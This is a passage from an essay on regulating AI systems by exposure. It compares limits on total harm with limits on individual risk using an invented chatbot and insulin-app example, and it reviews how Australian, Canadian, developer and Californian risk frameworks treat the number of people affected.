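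Another objection is that a person's own risk doesn't depend on how many others are exposed. Someone with a one in a million chance of injury is no worse off because a hundred million others face the same chance. This is true for that person, so users might reasonably ignore the total, but a regulator can't because it is responsible for everyone who is injured. The number of people exposed can also affect the individual when a common-cause failure harms more people at once than hospitals can treat.

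Considering only the number of people exposed can also neglect a small group at grave risk. A tool that sets drug doses for 50 patients will never harm as many people as a popular chatbot, but each patient may be in far more danger. At the same risk per person, a system with wider reach needs more testing, but this doesn't imply that systems with few users need little. Small groups need a separate limit on the risk to each person.

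Rights are harder to fit into the argument. If a city's facial recognition system leads to a wrongful arrest, the city can't excuse it because only one person was arrested. Requirements such as a right to an explanation or an appeal should likewise apply from the first person affected.

A precise number can make weak evidence look strong. An estimate of "12 million people" sounds more reliable than "somewhere between 2 and 59 million", even if both come from the same calculation. A company can check whether its decision would change anywhere within the range. If the system would need extra testing even at 2 million people, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If the requirement starts at 20 million, the company should either improve the estimate or assume the requirement applies.

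### Limits on total and individual risk

Suppose a regulator allows each system to cause at most five serious injuries a year, and also says that nobody's yearly risk of injury may exceed one in 10,000. Two invented systems apply for approval:

| | Travel chatbot | Insulin-dose app |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 100 million | 200 |
| Yearly risk per person | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Expected injuries a year | 10 | 2 |
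| Limit on total harm (5 a year) | Fails | Passes |
| Limit on individual risk (1 in 10,000) | Passes | Fails |

If the regulator limited only total harm, it would approve an app that injures one user in a hundred every year. It would approve the chatbot if it limited only individual risk, and would still have to approve it if the chatbot had ten times as many users and injured 100 people a year.

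If the regulator applies both limits, the highest acceptable risk per person is the smaller of 1 in 10,000 and 5 ÷ the number of people exposed. The two are equal at 50,000 people. Below that number, the acceptable risk doesn't depend on how many people are exposed, but above it, doubling the number exposed halves the acceptable risk. The regulator would therefore need to know only that a small system exposes fewer than 50,000 people, but would need a better estimate for a large one.

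The individual limit should apply to the people at highest risk, not the average user. If all ten of the chatbot's expected injuries were among 20,000 users with severe food allergies, their risk would be one in 2,000, five times the limit. Failures can be very uneven. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that language models' errors on school maths problems were strongly concentrated on a small subset of questions. People who often ask the questions a model gets wrong face a much higher risk than average.

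Both limits also have weaknesses. A company could avoid the limit on total harm by splitting one chatbot into ten products, each with its own allowance of five injuries. And either limit can block an improvement. Suppose the 200 insulin users would otherwise work out their doses by hand, and six of them would be injured each year. Rejecting the app would then cause four more injuries a year than approving it. The regulator should therefore compare the system with what people would do without it.

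### What impact assessments ask for

Government assessments mostly describe the number of people affected with a label rather than a figure. In Australia, most central government bodies must assess the AI uses covered by the government's AI policy, according to Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool*. An official rates the possible consequences of each risk on a five-step scale from insignificant to severe, and a second official approves the ratings.

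The table of guidance for these ratings, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix*, describes the number of people affected in words and gives no figures. Unfair discrimination is "minor" if it affects "a small number of individuals". Problems with access to services are "moderate" if they affect "a modest number of users", and a privacy risk is "severe" if it could expose the sensitive data of "a vast number" of people. Two officials might therefore disagree about whether 5,000 people is a small number or a large one.

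Each step also combines the number of people affected with how serious and lasting the harm is. Suppose a system wrongly cuts off the only income of 20 disabled people for a year. The official has to choose between "minor", based on the number of people, and "major", based on the harm itself. A reader who sees only the rating can't tell whether it reflects a small harm to many people or a grave harm to a few.

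Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making uses a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, to place a system in one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more outside review and human involvement in decisions. Good safeguards can reduce the score by 15%, enough to move a system just inside one level down to the next. The level definitions cover how serious, reversible and lasting the effects are, but not how many people they reach. This protects small groups better than a head count would, but a system that makes 500 decisions a year can get the same level as one that makes 5 million.

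The research tool *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) also uses labels. It matches a planned product with similar past incidents from a collection of 2,034. One feature it compares is "scale of operation", which has 16 possible values, such as "individual" and "enterprise". These labels are enough to find similar cases but not to estimate exposure, because an enterprise could have 50 customers or 50 million.

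The leading AI developers' safety frameworks do use numbers, but to count people harmed in a catastrophe. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its safeguards depend on what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, not on how many people use it. This is reasonable for biological weapons, because a single user could kill thousands of people who have never used the model, but it works less well for harms that happen to one user at a time.

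California's law on advanced models has the same gap. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident, so 500 deaths in 500 separate conversations wouldn't meet that definition.

Governments could close much of this gap by adding three questions to their forms: how many people the system will reach in a year, how high the risk is for the people most exposed, and what evidence supports each answer. Officials could choose from ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 people, since the evidence is often too limited for a more precise answer.
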